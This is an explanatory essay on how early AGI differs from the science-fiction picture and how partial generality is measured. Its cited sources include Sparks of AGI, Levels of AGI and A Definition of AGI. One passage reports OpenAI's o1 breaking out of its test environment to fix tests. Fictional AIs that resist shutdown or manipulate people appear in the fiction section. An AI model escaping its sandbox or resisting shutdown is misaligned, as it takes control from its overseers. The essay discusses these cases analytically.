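# Incomplete general intelligence: how early AGI differs from the science-fiction picture, and what its gaps mean for deployment risk

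## What does it mean to call an AI general but incomplete?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and the differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a reporter's account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). For its headline score, Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the organisation ARC Prize maintains. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize praised the result as a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

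Both had the same results but disagreed about what a system must do for the word to apply. That is hard to settle when the AI of late 2026 is general in some respects and plainly deficient in others.

### Models, agents and harnesses

These systems are built around a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a piece of text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of books, articles, web pages and code. The program writes an answer one word at a time, adding each predicted word to the text before predicting the next, as the machine-learning researcher Sébastien Bubeck explained in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

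A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare it to human working memory and criticize developers for relying on ever larger windows to make up for the lack of long-term memory.

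An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, in a loop, to complete a task. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or search the web. Other software runs the command, the result goes into the context window, and the model writes the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, determines which tools the model has, what it keeps from step to step, and what happens when a session outgrows the context window. One common solution is compaction, which replaces the older parts of the session with a summary.

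This sounds like plumbing, but the choice of harness can decide a result. ARC Prize ran Astra through its games with two of them. One was the same for every company's models and carried forward only the notes that Astra had written for itself. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long sessions, using features that OpenAI had designed for the purpose. At the maximum effort setting Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. At the low setting the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. (The 99.9% of the headlines came from the second harness at a setting between those two.)

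People who call "an AI" general may mean the model alone or the model with its harness, and the two can have different gaps. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points to this ambiguity but goes too far, since a harness without a capable model would solve nothing.

### Generality, performance and autonomy

Narrow AI does the one kind of task its makers built it for. Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* gives playing chess and solving protein structures as examples, and contrasts narrow AI with AGI. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly says that the landmark systems of past decades, up to AlphaGo and AlphaFold, were each trained for a particular purpose. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence.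 Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

AI systems differ in at least two ways: generality, which is the breadth of tasks a system can do, and performance, which is how well it does a given task compared with people. Ranking the three on a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, hides this distinction. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they could attempt almost any request. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued on roughly those grounds that AGI had already arrived.

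Autonomy, or how far a system acts without human direction or approval, is separate from both. A thermostat can run the heating all winter without anyone's approval, though it is neither general nor intelligent. Autonomy also depends on the deployment. A company can let a coding agent change a live database unsupervised, or require an engineer to approve every command from the same agent.

Definitions of AGI combine these ingredients differently. OpenAI's definition, quoted in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, includes all three: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind, who have proposed a formal scale of AGI levels, don't require autonomy. ARC Prize instead requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that did most paid work superbly and without supervision,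 but could never learn a new skill, would satisfy OpenAI's definition, at least until the work changed, and fail ARC Prize's. So calling an AI "incomplete" means little without specifying what a complete system would have.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" seems to be in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and artificial general intelligence would unsettle the balance between armed powers and give rivals a reason to strike first. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation.

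AI researchers arrived at the same term independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because, as he later told MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, offered "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but used it. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

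One attraction of the term was that it echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on testing it in humans.

Goertzel's early definition required an AGI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems that nobody knew about when its makers built it. Later definitions were less demanding. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the term first covered any task a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, then any task a person can do at a computer, and more recently most economically valuable computer tasks.

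Even so, Goertzel writes that no real-world intelligence will be totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. In that weak sense, every mind is incomplete, including a person's. The stronger claim, which matters for today's AI, is that a system with very broad abilities lacks particular ones that nearly every adult has and that ordinary work depends on.

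### GPT-4 and the list of missing parts

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the best-known version of that stronger claim in March 2023, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper describes their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4, which they had access to for months before its release. They called the model "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, a phrase that Marcus's *The Sparks of AGI?* quotes in order to attack it.

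The team set the standard benchmarks aside for two reasons, which Bubeck gave on the Microsoft podcast. First, OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so GPT-4 might have already seen the questions. It had certainly seen material from one benchmark, because it could reproduce an identifying code that Google had planted there to reveal such exposure. Second, tests written for people don't cover some abilities that people can be assumed to have. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, but those interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's events tomorrow.

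*Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes the tests the researchers improvised. They asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it proposed spreading the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop across them. They also asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked it to repair the code. GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place, which Bubeck took as evidence that the model had some concept of a unicorn.

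GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems but slip up when adding two numbers. This was an early case of what researchers now call a jagged profile, meaning performance far above people's at some tasks and below it at others that people find no harder. In one test, Bubeck gave GPT-4 a short sum, such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and asked which single digit to change so that the total would change in a specified way. A person would try the options, but GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text in its context window, and the model went on to produce justifications for it. Bubeck attributed the random choice to the model producing its output word by word, without planning ahead.

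*Sparks* closed with a list of what GPT-4 would need in order to become more general:

- calibrated confidence, since it gave wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones
- long-term memory, beyond the context window
- continual learning, because using the model did not change it
- personalisation, or lasting adaptation to a particular user or organisation
- planning and conceptual leaps, where a task needs working out in advance or a new idea
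- transparency and consistency, including explanations that agree with the model's other answers
- freedom from fallacies and biases, some of them picked up from human writing
- robustness to wording, as a small change in a question could alter the answer a good deal

These shortcomings differ in kind. GPT-4 lacked long-term memory and continual learning altogether, whereas calibration and consistency concern how well it did things it could already do, which was uneven. Transparency depends partly on what people can find out about the model, so even a very capable system might lack it. A harness can supply a kind of memory by saving notes to a file, but it is much less obvious what one could add to a model to give it good judgement about its own errors.

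Critics objected to the method. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein that the experiments were "not reproducible", because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. According to The New York Times, Microsoft's researchers had used an early version that had not yet been tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft described the public version as less powerful. An outsider who got a worse answer from the public version therefore had not refuted the team's results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that nobody could seriously test the central claim without access to the training data.

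Bubeck and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their introduction, where they called their approach subjective and informal and said it might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University cited this admission as a sign that companies were using the form of a research paper for publicity. That is a little harsh, because the obvious benchmarks really were contaminated. But contamination is a reason to write new tests that others can repeat, and one-off prompts to a version of the model that outsiders could not use are a poor substitute.

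Marcus also asked whether a calculator or Siri might count as an early yet incomplete AGI. The calculator is easy to dismiss because it has no generality. Siri is harder to dismiss because Bubeck and colleagues set no limit on how much a system could lack and still be called an AGI.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raised a related worry about evidence from inside the models. Some researchers had read meaningful patterns there as signs of human-like intelligence, but the paper showed that such patterns also appear in far simpler methods that nobody has linked to AGI. It also reviewed research on how readily people see minds in these patterns. The experiments bear only indirectly on *Sparks*, which relied on behaviour, but people may be just as prone to see minds in behaviour.

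These problems cast more doubt on the successes the paper reports than on the failures. A clever answer may have been memorised from the training data, but memorisation doesn't explain a wrong sum on new numbers, though better wording might sometimes have fixed it. The paper's list of missing parts has also stayed relevant longer than its experiments. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used a framework from the study of human intelligence to assess the models of the day, and scored their long-term memory storage near zero. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, an essay from around the launch of that model, still lists memory and continuous learning among the likely gaps, and judgement and insight as other possible ones. It acknowledges that each is debatable, because ChatGPT had a form of memory by then.

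One limit, the inability to prove new theorems, has gone entirely. Bubeck said on the podcast that GPT-4 could not prove a theorem that humans did not know how to prove, and that doing so would be a very clean demonstration of new knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, with proofs that a computer can check (Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, 2026). The argument about AGI still continued. Progress on planning, memory and reliability has been more mixed since 2023, as the later sections on each describe.

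## What does the science-fiction picture of AGI assume?

Bubeck and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an ordinary adult, but popular discussion of AGI often uses the thinking machines of film and television as the standard. That picture combines at least seven assumptions: the AGI is one unified mind, is good at everything, has a lasting self with a full memory, has its own goals, acts independently of human operators, is conscious, and arrives on a definite date. Each of these could be true of a real system while others are false, and even the famous fictional machines don't all fit every assumption.

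### Taking the picture apart

HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs the spacecraft, plays chess and chats with the crew, all as one character. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is a single mind on a much larger scale. She admits to her user, Theodore, that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. A present-day chatbot also talks to many people at once, but its developer runs many copies of the same model to make this possible. Information from one copy's conversation doesn't reach the others unless other software passes it on.

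HAL says that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, shortly before it wrongly predicts that an antenna part will fail. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is a better guide to real systems because his abilities are jagged. He calculates far faster than his crewmates but struggles for years to understand a joke. Even so, he has a lasting self and an almost perfect memory. These two traits can also exist separately, since a database can keep every record without having a self, and a person with severe amnesia still has wishes and experiences.

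Goals and independence are easy to confuse. Ava, the humanoid robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to leave the compound where her maker keeps her locked up, and she manipulates a visiting programmer into helping her. For most of the film she has a goal of her own but no independence. The thermostat in the previous section has independence but no goal of its own. Skynet, the military computer in the Terminator films, has both. In *Terminator 2* (1991) it controls America's strategic weapons without human decisions, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war.

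The Star Trek episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989) treats consciousness and ability as separate questions. A scientist wants to dismantle the android Data, and a hearing must decide whether Data is property or may refuse. The scientist concedes that Data is intelligent. The judge rules that Data may choose, but admits she can't settle what he is.

The science-fiction picture also assumes that AGI arrives at a specific moment. Skynet, for example, becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. The other assumptions don't require such a moment, because a conscious, unified mind could develop as gradually as a child's does. Forecasters can also work without a single arrival date.

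### Why the assumptions seem to belong together

People have nearly all of these properties at once, which makes the combination look natural. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this habit of thought the "creature frame" in *The Resource Frame* (2026). Evolution selected whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so every intelligence we know came with a drive to preserve itself. AI developers select trained parameters, designs and training methods that do well on tasks, and the system's own survival isn't part of the objective. Drexler thinks AI development is more like breeding dogs and cattle for human purposes than like evolution in the wild.

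Drexler adds, however, that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to stay alive and gain power, so a model can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. He regards these learned patterns as easier to modify than an evolved drive.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The incident is evidence that a model can persist at a task people set, using means nobody had approved. It is weaker evidence that a model can have a goal that outlasts the task, as Ava does, though the difference may not matter much to an operator whose system has just left its test environment.

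### What researchers found in the stories

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- machines that fulfil one's desires, and people who no longer need each other
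- power over others, and machines that turn against us

Control connects each hope to its corresponding fear. The machine uprising is only one of the eight hopes and fears, but it tends to dominate discussion in English-speaking countries.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* reports that fictional AI usually has a human body, and that portrayals tend towards either utopia or disaster. Published in December 2018 with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, it summarises four workshops with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers.

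Much of this follows from the needs of storytelling. Film and television need bodies on the screen, audiences identify easily with human actors, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. There are exceptions. The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels run spaceships and societies, and Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool.

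The Royal Society worried that images of humanoid robots would draw attention away from duller existing problems, such as biased automated decisions and fragile digital infrastructure. Debate about work suffers similarly if people picture only robots taking over jobs one for one and overlook new kinds of business. This is plausible, but the document reports workshop discussions and is not a systematic review. A count of themes in 300 works also doesn't measure how much those works changed people's minds.

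### Why a story is poor evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about advanced AI for decades, wants the Terminator films kept out of the argument about it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply is about the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

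His central point is that stories don't use probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread the chances over several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in its details. The result then gets a short label, which makes the details look like "a single package". If, for illustration, each of the seven assumptions had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.7^7, or about 8%. They aren't fully independent, so the true figure would differ, but someone who pictures Skynet is unlikely to consider the combined probability.

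Yudkowsky also objects to starting with the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" He loosely estimates that singling out such a detailed scenario from all possible futures would take 100 bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. That narrowing is nearly all the work, and anyone who starts with the question has skipped it. The question also turns the discussion into a contest between humans and machines, and leaves out how differently an AI might be designed. He says viewers treat the film as if it were a historical precedent, even though they don't believe it.

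If the Terminator films are no evidence that AI will rebel, it is also a mistake to treat the idea's origin in films as evidence that AI will be safe. Yudkowsky does allow, however, that an author's choices may carry some weight as a personal forecast.

### What the stories get right

Fiction can still be useful as a thought experiment when the reader can check the reasoning without trusting the plot. HAL is a good example. In the sequel film *2010* (1984), HAL's designer discovers that it killed most of the crew because it could not reconcile two instructions, not because it had a grudge or wanted to rule. Its basic purpose was to process information accurately and without concealment, but officials had ordered it, without telling the crew, to hide the mission's real aim from the two astronauts who were awake.

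In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot fails in a similar way because two of its rules conflict. Asimov's robots must prevent harm to humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. On Mercury, an engineer casually sends a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. The order was casual, so the rule of obedience is weak, and Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its rule of self-protection. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two rules balance, talking nonsense. One of the engineers then risks his own life so that the rule against harm overrides the other two.

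Both faults arise when people poorly specify what they want, which is just as possible with an incomplete system. Neither requires the machine to be conscious or superhuman, or to have escaped human control.

### General ability without a single mind

The most developed alternative to the fictional picture drops the assumption that AGI is a single mind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the particular tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and calls each one a service. No single service needs every ability. To cover all tasks, a society needs a general capacity to develop new services, and AI can increasingly automate that development too. In this model, called "comprehensive AI services", general intelligence is a property of the whole collection of services, and agents are one kind of product among many.

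Drexler uses translation as an example of how a system could be highly capable without the other traits in the science-fiction picture. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Separate services also make checking easier, since developers can test each component alone and have independent systems criticise one another's work. A single self-modifying agent would be harder to build and control, and Drexler concludes that it would offer "no compelling value" in return.

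Drexler does not claim that services are safe. They could help malicious people, or help somebody build the kind of agent he considers unnecessary. He concedes that there is no clear boundary between services and such agents, and he expects people to build these agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

After discussing the model with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed, but he doubted that the arrangement would last, for three reasons. First, many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Second, different tasks draw on the same mental faculties, so it would be more efficient to build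 those once, in one system. Third, competition would push people out, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it.

Later events supported Ngo's view on shared faculties. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the original, points out that Drexler had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. His report gave the impression that each task would have its own model, trained from scratch. Today the same language model can write code, translate and tutor.

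Researchers at Google DeepMind have since revived the idea of distributed intelligence and adapted it to language models. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them an AGI. They describe a financial report in which one agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. A single agent with search and coding tools could do all of this today, so their stronger argument is that the best models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses will often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. People might even be part of the patchwork, supplying narrow skills to a network that sets the objectives.

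Such an AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Developers mostly check for danger by testing individual models, and those tests could miss an AGI of this kind.

The usual reply is that economic pressure favours unified, autonomous agents. The LessWrong discussion *AGI isn't just a technology* says it took only weeks in June 2020 for somebody to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it act on its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

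This reply runs two properties together. The pressure towards autonomy is strong and has had visible effects, since an agent that finishes a job saves more labour than one that stops for approval at each step. The pressure towards a single lasting mind is weaker. Companies can get the benefits of shared faculties by running many short-lived copies of one model, and Drexler notes that these copies can share improvements without any continuing self. The systems of late 2026 therefore match the fictional picture in some places and depart from it in others:

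| Assumption | Fictional example | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One unified mind | HAL | Many copies of one model, each in a harness and sometimes in teams |
| Even competence | HAL, by its own account | Jagged: new mathematical proofs, but weaker open-ended work |
| Lasting self with full memory | Data | A limited context window, plus saved notes and summaries |
| Goals of its own | Ava | Pursue assigned tasks, sometimes by unapproved means; lasting goals are disputed |
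| Independence from operators | Skynet | Varies by deployment |
| Consciousness | Samantha | No agreed test |
| Arrival on a definite date | Skynet, 29 August 1997 | No agreed date, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed |

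## How can partial generality be measured?

If AGI can arrive in parts, researchers need a way to determine which parts a system has and how good each one is. They must choose which tasks to test, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results into one verdict. Research groups have made these choices differently, so two groups can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

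### A grid of breadth and skill

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to the claim that chatbots already qualify. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, which makes consciousness and resemblance to the brain irrelevant. They also left out physical tasks, but required two abilities that many tests neglect: learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

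Their scale is a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and six levels of performance:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
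| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Without this restriction, a chatbot with basic Welsh would rank above well over 90% of British adults at Welsh, because most of them speak none, yet it could still be worse than the median Welsh speaker.

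To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1, "Emerging AGI", overall. They thought Level 2 best matched what most people had previously meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's definition was closer to Level 4.

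Later papers sometimes misreport this grid. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute writes that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. The grid does put language models in that category, but only for the few tasks they did well.

Autonomy has its own scale, also from 0 to 5. A person may use no AI, or use it as a tool (a grammar checker), a consultant (summarising documents on request), a collaborator (a chess training partner), an expert that leads the work while people give feedback, or a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels feasible, and Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Companies have since given less capable agents a good deal of independence.

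The grid's main weakness is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass. They guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also wrote that, to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These statements are in tension, because a pass mark below 100% allows some failures. Until somebody sets the mark, supporters can dismiss any failure a critic finds as untypical.

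A different complaint comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They argue that generality comes in degrees, so two columns are too few to forecast a system's impact. Apart from a null level for systems that can't do anything, they propose five:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a group of closely related tasks, such as board games
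- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks in all domains

They rated AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3. They also rated autonomy, goal complexity, and "efficacy", meaning how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Claude scored one level higher than ChatGPT on all three, despite being equally general. The Waymo car was less general than either but more autonomous, and it scored higher on efficacy because it drives in real traffic.

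This scale makes finer distinctions but is no more exact. The first two levels require "mastery", the next two require only that the agent operates successfully, and none specifies a percentile. Deciding whether a system covers the majority of human domains also requires a list of those domains.

### Ten abilities borrowed from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* supplies such a list. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they take their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of statistics on which of people's test scores tend to rise and fall together. It has general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities. According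 to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and made the rest into ten domains.

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
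| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what yesterday's conversation was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
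| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; tell whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums and copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 30-point gain came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Sight and hearing, both of which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment, together made up a third of the gain. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero, and the score for retrieval did not improve either. Both models could produce ideas quickly, but neither earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confidently invented facts).

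Hendrycks and colleagues chose to describe tasks and give examples rather than write a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. For some tasks they name an existing dataset, though they usually treat a good score on it as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to reword questions, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. This design should remain useful, since developers can't train a model on tests that don't exist yet. The drawback is that two graders can reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

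The weights are also debatable. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse, although planning matters far more to an employer. A system that could not plan at all could therefore score 99. The sample planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights, and GPT-5 earned the point for planning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable and that they chose equal ones to reward breadth. They add that they were measuring a mind, not trying to predict which jobs AI will automate.

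Nobody seems to have published a profile of a 2026 model. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its frontier-model scores from the 2025 paper. The 57% is more than a year old, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the state of AI today or to assume that the zero for memory storage still holds.

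### Two averages and what they hide

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The ordinary arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Written as fractions, the scores give:

(1 × 1 × … × 1 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

One calculation makes the system nearly an AGI and the other makes it nothing of the kind. The results move closer together as the weak domain improves:

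| Score in the weakest domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

The arithmetic mean suits a buyer who can choose which work to hand over. If there were ten equally common kinds of job, each using one ability, a system with this profile could do 90% of them, and people could do the rest. The mean also suits anyone tracking progress, because an improvement in any domain raises it.

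The geometric mean suits work that needs all the abilities at once. An assistant that reasons well but forgets every client overnight can't run an account for a year, and better reasoning won't fix that. But near zero, tiny differences in one score can change this average dramatically. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get exactly 0%, so the geometric mean reflects none of what changed between 2023 and 2025. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead, its geometric mean would have been about 39%. Where a single failure is enough to stop the job, the lowest score is simpler and less misleading than either average.

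For some dangers, a system's highest score on any single ability matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack power grids could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which abilities appear, because an AI with strong chemical engineering skills and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous. An average score would not reveal that combination.

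Hendrycks and colleagues combine the domain scores arithmetically, by adding them up, yet they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. A geometric mean or a minimum would fit that comparison better. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total, though headlines tend to give only the total.

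### Comparing each ability with real people

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second scheme, which is closer to a testing programme than the 2023 grid is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. For instance, GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning doesn't show what share of adults would have done worse.

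Burnell and colleagues' list also has ten items. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Compared with Hendrycks and colleagues, they give planning more prominence and treat learning and metacognition as separate faculties. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it.

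Under the protocol, testers first give the system a wide range of independently audited tasks, kept private so that no model can train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty and state how uncertain each figure is.

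Morris and colleagues, by contrast, compare a system only with people skilled at the task, so the "50th percentile" can be a much higher bar in their Google DeepMind scheme than in this one.

Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is also harder than it sounds, because few people do it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the true share must be larger, but it would still be far below half. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in every faculty as matching at least half of the sample, but such a system would be better rounded than most of the people who took the tests.

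The two schemes also differ in how they treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues say that looking up facts on the web hides a chatbot's poor recall, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". Burnell and colleagues would test the system as users get it, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest of the system and the model alone may behave differently. They admit that a test of historical memory measures searching if it allows web search, and that a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

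The better approach depends on the purpose. An engineer choosing what to fix needs to know where the model itself falls short. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product needs to know how the whole system performs on the hospital's own tasks. Burnell and colleagues agree that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the system on those tasks.

The scheme is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. No one has yet shown how closely a weakness in one faculty predicts failure at actual work. It seems reasonable that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but Burnell and colleagues say this still needs evidence.

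### Learning new skills efficiently

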